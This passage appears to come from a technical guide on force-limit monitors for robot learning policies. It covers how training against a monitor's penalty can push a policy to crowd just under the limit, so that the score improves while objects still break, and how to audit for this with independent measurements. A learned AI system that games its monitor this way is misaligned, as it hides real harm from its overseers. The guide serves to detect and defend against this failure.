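2. Take the limit from a source that does not depend on the policy, such as a damage test on the object, the contact limit for the body part at risk or the joint's data sheet. This can be the hardest step. Fan and colleagues added a trial rule against twisting loads by changing seven files, and scored 600 stored rollouts with it in 1.3 seconds. They kept it out of the results because they could not justify the limit, which came from a rating for a different kind of load.

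3. Decide when the rule applies. Where a task requires the contact, switch the rule off for that stage only, or replace it with a higher limit. Pulling a drawer may justify 40 N, but it does not justify unlimited force.

4. Allow for error and delay. For later review, subtract the likely sensor error from the limit. For live stopping, subtract the overshoot $kvT$ as well. If the result is below the smallest force that the robot can detect, reduce its speed near the object.

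5. Test the rule on careful runs by a person or a scripted controller. If these break it, find out why before using it on a policy.

6. Score stored rollouts at half the limit, at the limit and at twice the limit. If the better of two policies changes, report all three results.

7. Measure false stops during normal work. If there are none in 30 hours, the true rate is below one in ten hours with 95% confidence.

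8. Measure misses by staging contacts slightly above the limit, using an instrument or spare objects. If the monitor detects all of 60, it probably misses fewer than 5% of similar contacts. Include short impacts and slow squeezes, because a setting that detects one may miss the other.

9. Set review and stopping separately. A false flag costs a reviewer a few minutes, so the review limit can be strict. A live stop interrupts the task and may spill or drop what the robot is carrying, so it needs fewer false alarms. If no live setting gives both few false stops and few misses, slow the robot down or soften the gripper.

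10. Repeat the tests after any change to the gripper, payload, sensors or policy, and store the version of the limits with every result. Otherwise, a fall in violations could come from a looser limit.

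## Training a policy against a monitor

Once a monitor works well, a developer may want to train with it by subtracting reward whenever the policy exceeds a limit. This usually reduces violations, but it can also push the policy's forces up to just below the limit, where weaker objects still break without the monitor flagging anything.

Suppose a monitor allows grip forces of up to 40 N, and the force needed to break an object is normally distributed with a mean of 45 N and a standard deviation of 5 N. The table compares three policies using these invented figures.

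| Policy | Grips above 40 N | Objects that break |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: 30 N on average, with a standard deviation of 4 N | 0.6% | 1% |
| After training: always 39.9 N | 0% | 15% |
| For comparison: always 30 N | 0% | 0.1% |

Training eliminated the few remaining violations that the monitor recorded, but the policy now breaks about 15 times as many objects. The 40 N limit looked adequate before training only because few grips came near it. A developer who plans to train against a limit should set it on the assumption that every grip will reach it. Here that means a limit of about 33 N to keep breakage near 1%, or 30 N for 0.1%.

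### When a limit binds

Researchers usually write safe training as a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

$J_r$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns per rollout, $J_c$ is its average cost, such as the number of violations, and $d$ is the cost limit.

In the simplest case, the policy chooses one grip force $F$, up to a hard limit $L$. If reward rises with force all the way to $L$, the best permitted force is $L$ itself. This can happen when the robot drops fewer objects by gripping harder. Similarly, when finishing sooner earns more reward, the best permitted speed is the speed limit. If reward instead peaks at 25 N because harder grips visibly crush the object, a 40 N limit doesn't change the best force.

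Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a matching result for average cost. If every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the cost limit, then the best policy within the limit has an average cost exactly equal to it. The proof mixes two policies. Suppose the limit is 5 violations per rollout, a careful policy averages 2, and a reckless policy averages 20 but earns more reward. Using the reckless policy in one rollout out of six raises the average to exactly 5 and earns more reward than the careful policy alone, so the careful policy was not the best one within the limit.

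The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. According to the same paper, standard methods often settle at a cost below the limit. The paper treats the unused cost as a missed chance to earn reward, and its method raises the cost towards the limit whenever the policy is below it. On a simulated navigation task, this method earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and stayed closer to the limit. Raising the cost makes sense if the limit already includes a safety margin, but if the limit is only a rough estimate of where harm begins, the method uses up whatever margin the policy had left.

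### Four penalty shapes

The shape of the penalty determines how close to the limit a policy settles. In the next table, reward rises by 0.01 points for each extra newton of grip, and the monitor's limit is again 40 N.

| Penalty | At 20 N | At 39.9 N | At 45 N | At 80 N | Where the grip settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail: 1 point above 40 N | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Just under 40 N |
| Growing above the limit: 0.1 points per newton over 40 N | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | At 40 N |
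| Growing from zero: 0.02 points per newton | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | As low as the task allows |
| Limit with a margin: 0.1 points per newton over 30 N | 0 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 5 | At 30 N |

A pass-or-fail penalty is the same for 45 N and 80 N if both exceed the limit, so it doesn't limit the size of a violation. A penalty that increases with force above the limit does, provided it rises faster than the reward. If each extra newton added 0.15 points of reward and a smaller penalty, the policy would score higher by exceeding the limit. A penalty that increases from zero force discourages all force, including the force needed to lift the object. If that penalty outweighs the reward for success, the policy scores highest by not gripping the object.

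Real grips vary, so training leaves some room below a pass-or-fail limit to avoid accidental violations. If the force has standard deviation $\sigma$ around a target $m$, each extra newton earns $g$, and a violation costs $P$, the best target satisfies

$$g = \frac{P}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{L-m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. With $g$ = 0.01, $P$ = 1 and $\sigma$ = 1 N, the target is 37.3 N and 6.5% of objects break. Making the penalty ten times larger lowers the target by less than 1 N, to 36.5 N, and 4.9% still break. Better force control makes matters worse. With $\sigma$ = 0.2 N and the original penalty, the target rises to 39.3 N and breakage to 13%, because the policy can now work closer to the limit without crossing it.

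Starting the penalty at a lower force is more effective. The margin this leaves also has to cover sensor error. If the sensor reads 5% low, a policy that holds the reading at 39.9 N is gripping with 42 N, and 27% of the objects break. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses a progressively increasing penalty to keep the policy inside its limit, partly because training often becomes unstable near that limit.

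A developer can also leave the margin adjustable. *FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) trained assembly policies that receive the force limit as an input and lose reward in proportion to any force above it. The limit varied during training, so an operator can lower it later without retraining. If nobody knows how much force a part needs, the robot starts with a limit of 7.5 N and raises it each time an attempt runs out of time. One snap-fit connector needed 15 N. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty.

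On a real arm inserting a peg, the *FORGE* policy succeeded in 84% of 45 trials with a mean force of 5.5 N. At one setting of the arm's stiffness, a version trained without the penalty succeeded in 64% with a mean force of 6.9 N. But the version without the penalty had a slightly lower peak force, 11.9 N compared with 12.8 N, so this comparison does not show that the penalty reduces peak force.

### Constrained training in *SafeVLA*

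*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the constrained problem to a simulated household robot that had to find objects, pick them up, or do both. Five rules covered collisions in tight corners, collisions with objects no longer in the camera's view, damage to nearby fragile items, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment. Every violation counted as one point, whether the robot brushed against something or crashed into it.

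Training maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and keeps adjusting the weight $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of each adjustment. While the average cost is above the limit, the weight rises and safety counts for more. Once the cost falls below the limit, the weight falls and reward counts for more again. The method therefore pulls the average cost towards the limit from both sides.

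The team compared this with training on task reward alone and with training on task reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average cost per rollout.

| Task | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | *SafeVLA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%; 12.4 | 75.0%; 4.8 | 86.5%; 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%; 7.1 | 91.8%; 7.5 | 92.8%; 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%; 43.4 | 45.0%; 18.2 | 63.7%; 8.1 |

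The *SafeVLA* policy's total cost across the three tasks was 84% lower than that of the policy trained on task reward alone, and its success rate was slightly higher. Its worst rollouts also improved, and none had a cost above 10. On tasks that were impossible for the robot to complete, the *SafeVLA* policy averaged a cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the other policy. It tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop, which is appropriate when a robot can't complete a task, for example because a drawer is jammed.

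These gains depended on the policy encountering hazards during training. When the team trained it the same way in simple one-room scenes without hazards, cost on the object-finding task rose to 5.0 and success fell to 64.5%.

The team set each cost limit at a fifth of the cost that the task-only policy had reached in training, which gave a limit of about 2.3 for finding an object. The cost of *SafeVLA*'s policy on that task was about 80% of the limit. Estimating the other two limits from the test costs in the table puts its cost at about 93% of the limit for finding and picking up an object, but only 26% for picking up alone. Stricter limits led to lower costs and looser limits to higher ones, as would be expected if the limits were constraining the policy.

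A limit on average cost can still permit rollouts with many violations. An average of one violation per rollout could mean ten violations in every tenth rollout and none in the rest. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) addresses this by training a second network to estimate the smallest future safety margin. Training optimizes only the task reward while this estimate stays above a small buffer, and only safety when it drops below. Across five navigation and handling environments, average cost was 57% lower than with *SafeVLA*, and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

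The buffer allows for errors in the estimate, but the training does not reward the policy for staying well clear of it. The margins come from a vision-language model that scores camera images, for example on how close the nearest obstacle is. An overloaded joint or a hard grip on a steel mug would look harmless in those images, so this training could not discourage either.

### Training on damage scores and safe–unsafe pairs

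Balaji and colleagues used their damage formula as a penalty in reinforcement learning. At every step, the policy lost reward in proportion to the health that any object lost. They tried this in three ways and counted the rollouts that completed the task safely:

| Task | Method | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve a cereal box | Steer an existing policy by choosing the random noise it starts from | 13% | 33% |
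| Move a cup of water | Retrain an existing policy | 20% | 100% |
| Place a plate | Train from scratch | Almost 0% | Over 80% |

The penalty clearly helped in simulation, especially where training could change the whole policy. But the penalty is zero for any force below an object's limit, so two fingers squeezing the simulated wineglass with 14.9 N each are penalized no more than two squeezing it with 3 N each. As in the imitation tests, the team scored the finished policies with the same formula, so even a perfect result would not show how far below the limits the forces stayed. On a physical arm, the team tested only policies trained by imitation.

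Fan and colleagues used their monitor, *SafeVLA-Bench* (a separate project from *SafeVLA*), to retrain $\pi_{0.5}$ on ten simulated tabletop tasks. The policy first made 1,600 attempts. It succeeded in 1,577, but broke a safety rule in 202 of those. They then formed 607 pairs of successful attempts, each with one safe and one unsafe attempt from the same starting position. Training on these pairs made the policy more likely than the original to reproduce the safe attempt and less likely to reproduce the unsafe one. The policy could not have learned this difference from success labels alone, because both attempts in every pair had succeeded.

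They also tried simply imitating selected successes. Each policy faced the same 200 test rollouts.

| Training | Success | Safe rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| Imitate random successes | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Imitate random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Imitate the safe successes with the widest margins | 98.5% | 86.5% |
| Learn from pairs (mean of three runs) | 98.7% | 90.8% |

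The three runs with pairs all improved on the original, reaching 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%. The method needs both safe and unsafe successes to form pairs, so it could not use three starting positions in one task where all the policy's successes were unsafe.

Nearly all the unsafe successes involved pushing another object more than 5 mm. The study is therefore good evidence that a policy can learn from a monitor's labels to avoid bumping things in familiar tasks, but it tells us very little about excess force.

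### How far crowding below the limit has been shown

Neither a count of violations nor a severity score can reveal crowding, because the count ignores how far below the limit each safe rollout stayed and the severity score gives every safe rollout a zero. When Fan and colleagues chose the safe rollouts with the widest margins instead of random safe ones, this raised the safety rate by half a percentage point, or one rollout in 200. The policy may have learned to keep a wider margin on all the others, but none of the reported scores would show it.

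Scoring the same rollouts at several force limits gives a rough picture of the peak forces below the monitor's limit. The rates that Fan and colleagues found at 100 and 200 N imply that about 18% of tabletop successes and 25% of kitchen successes broke no rule at the 200 N limit but had a peak force between 100 and 200 N. Nobody had trained these policies against the monitor, so the figures are a baseline. If the same calculation showed many more rollouts just under 200 N after training, that would be a sign of crowding below the limit.

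Yuan, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Modulated Dexterity*, plot fingertip forces as an operator steers a robot hand to pick up a playing card. Their controller backs the finger away from the table only when the force exceeds a 3 N limit. It cut the share of time spent above the limit from 13.0% to 5.9%, and the average excess during that time from about 2.5 N to less than 1 N. A correction that begins at the limit thus still allows some force above it. But an operator chose these movements, so the readings do not show what an optimised policy would do.

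The case for crowding is strongest for limits on average cost, where there is a proof, a method that deliberately seeks the limit, and a policy in *SafeVLA* whose costs rose and fell with the limit. For grip and contact force, crowding remains a prediction. *SafeVLA*, *OopsieVerse* and the retraining of $\pi_{0.5}$ neither confirm it nor rule it out, because all three score violations or damage and not the forces below the limit. A developer with a force log can check for crowding by plotting the peak force of every rollout before and after training. If the share of peaks within 10% of the limit rises sharply, the policy is crowding it.

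### Policies without force input

Some policies cannot reliably stay under a force limit because their inputs don't show how much force they are applying. If a policy receives only images and joint positions, and these are the same for a 10 N and a 60 N grip, it will choose its next action in the same way in both cases. A penalty can train it to be gentler in general, but not to let go when the force is too high. If the policy also receives the positions it commanded, it may sometimes be able to infer force from the gap between the commanded and actual gripper positions.

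*Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (Brouwer, Citron and colleagues, 2025) tested how much force readings matter when a robot reaches into a crowded cabinet. The arm had to push past 25 to 28 objects, pick up a red one with a suction cup and bring it out. An operator recorded 100 demonstrations while watching a display that turned red as the force approached its limit. The team trained policies on these demonstrations with and without force readings and ran each policy 40 times.

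A reaction counted as failed when the force exceeded its limit and the arm moved less than 5 mm in the next 0.8 seconds. The policy without force readings failed to react 412 times. The policy with readings from both the arm's joints and touch sensors on the sides of its tool failed 22 times and completed 80% more attempts. The count covers every time step, so one long jam could account for many of the 412 failures. The gap is still large, and a plausible explanation is that the operator had moved away because the display turned red, while the policy without force readings had to guess the reason from the camera image.

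These policies learned by imitation, so the study does not test a penalty. The team set the force limits by pushing the robot into plastic cups and cardboard tea boxes until they cracked, buckled or tore, then averaging the force this took. Like the average used for tomatoes, these limits do not protect the weaker objects, so a policy that crowded just under them could still do a lot of damage.

In *FORGE*'s peg tests, removing the force input raised the mean force from 5.5 to 7.1 N and the peak from 12.8 to 14.2 N, while success stayed about the same. The policy's predictions that the peg was in place also became less reliable. They were correct 59% of the time, compared with 100% with force input.

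Adding a force limiter after training is unreliable. Yuan and colleagues trained one card-picking policy on the operator's raw commands and switched on their force controller only when the policy ran. That policy never lifted the card in 18 attempts. A policy trained on the commands as corrected by the controller did best, and even one trained on demonstrations made without the controller lifted the card 56% of the time. It is better to run the limiter while recording the demonstrations, so that the policy learns movements that work with it.

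### Auditing with separate measurements

To find out whether training made the robot safer or only improved its score, a developer needs a measurement that training did not use. A dummy egg with a force sensor inside could measure grip force. Someone can inspect real objects for damage after the time it usually takes to show. A separate set of cameras can measure how close the robot comes to people.

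The measurement used to check the policy has to differ in substance from the monitor's. Zhang and colleagues tested *SafeVLA* on five new rules, which a language model had proposed after analysing the robots' behaviour. The average penalty under these rules was 0.5, compared with 11.1 for the policy trained on task reward alone. But at least 95% of the violations of each new rule also broke one of the original five, so the test mostly measured behaviour that training had already penalised. A sensor inside the object is a stronger check because its readings can differ from the monitor's.

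If $n$ independent trials find no harm, the highest rate of harm consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no harm in 300 trials, the true rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials. A few failures do not make the audit useless, but they raise the bound:

| Harmful trials in 300 | Upper bound on the true rate |
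|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

Severe crowding takes far fewer trials to detect. If a policy breaks 15% of objects, as in the 39.9 N example, 20 trials have a 96% chance of including at least one breakage. A developer who knows how strong the real objects are can also predict the damage without breaking any, from a run of readings near 40 N on an instrumented object.

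The bound applies only to conditions like those in the audit. Three hundred grips on identical eggs in the same position provide little evidence about eggs of other sizes or a robot that approaches from the side, so the trials should vary in the same ways as the robot's normal work.

The developer also has to avoid using the audit results in training, including to choose between versions of the policy. Suppose ten versions each harm 1% of objects. Each has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without harm, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 40%. A developer who picks a version because it harmed nothing in its trials should run another 300 trials on it before relying on the 1% bound.
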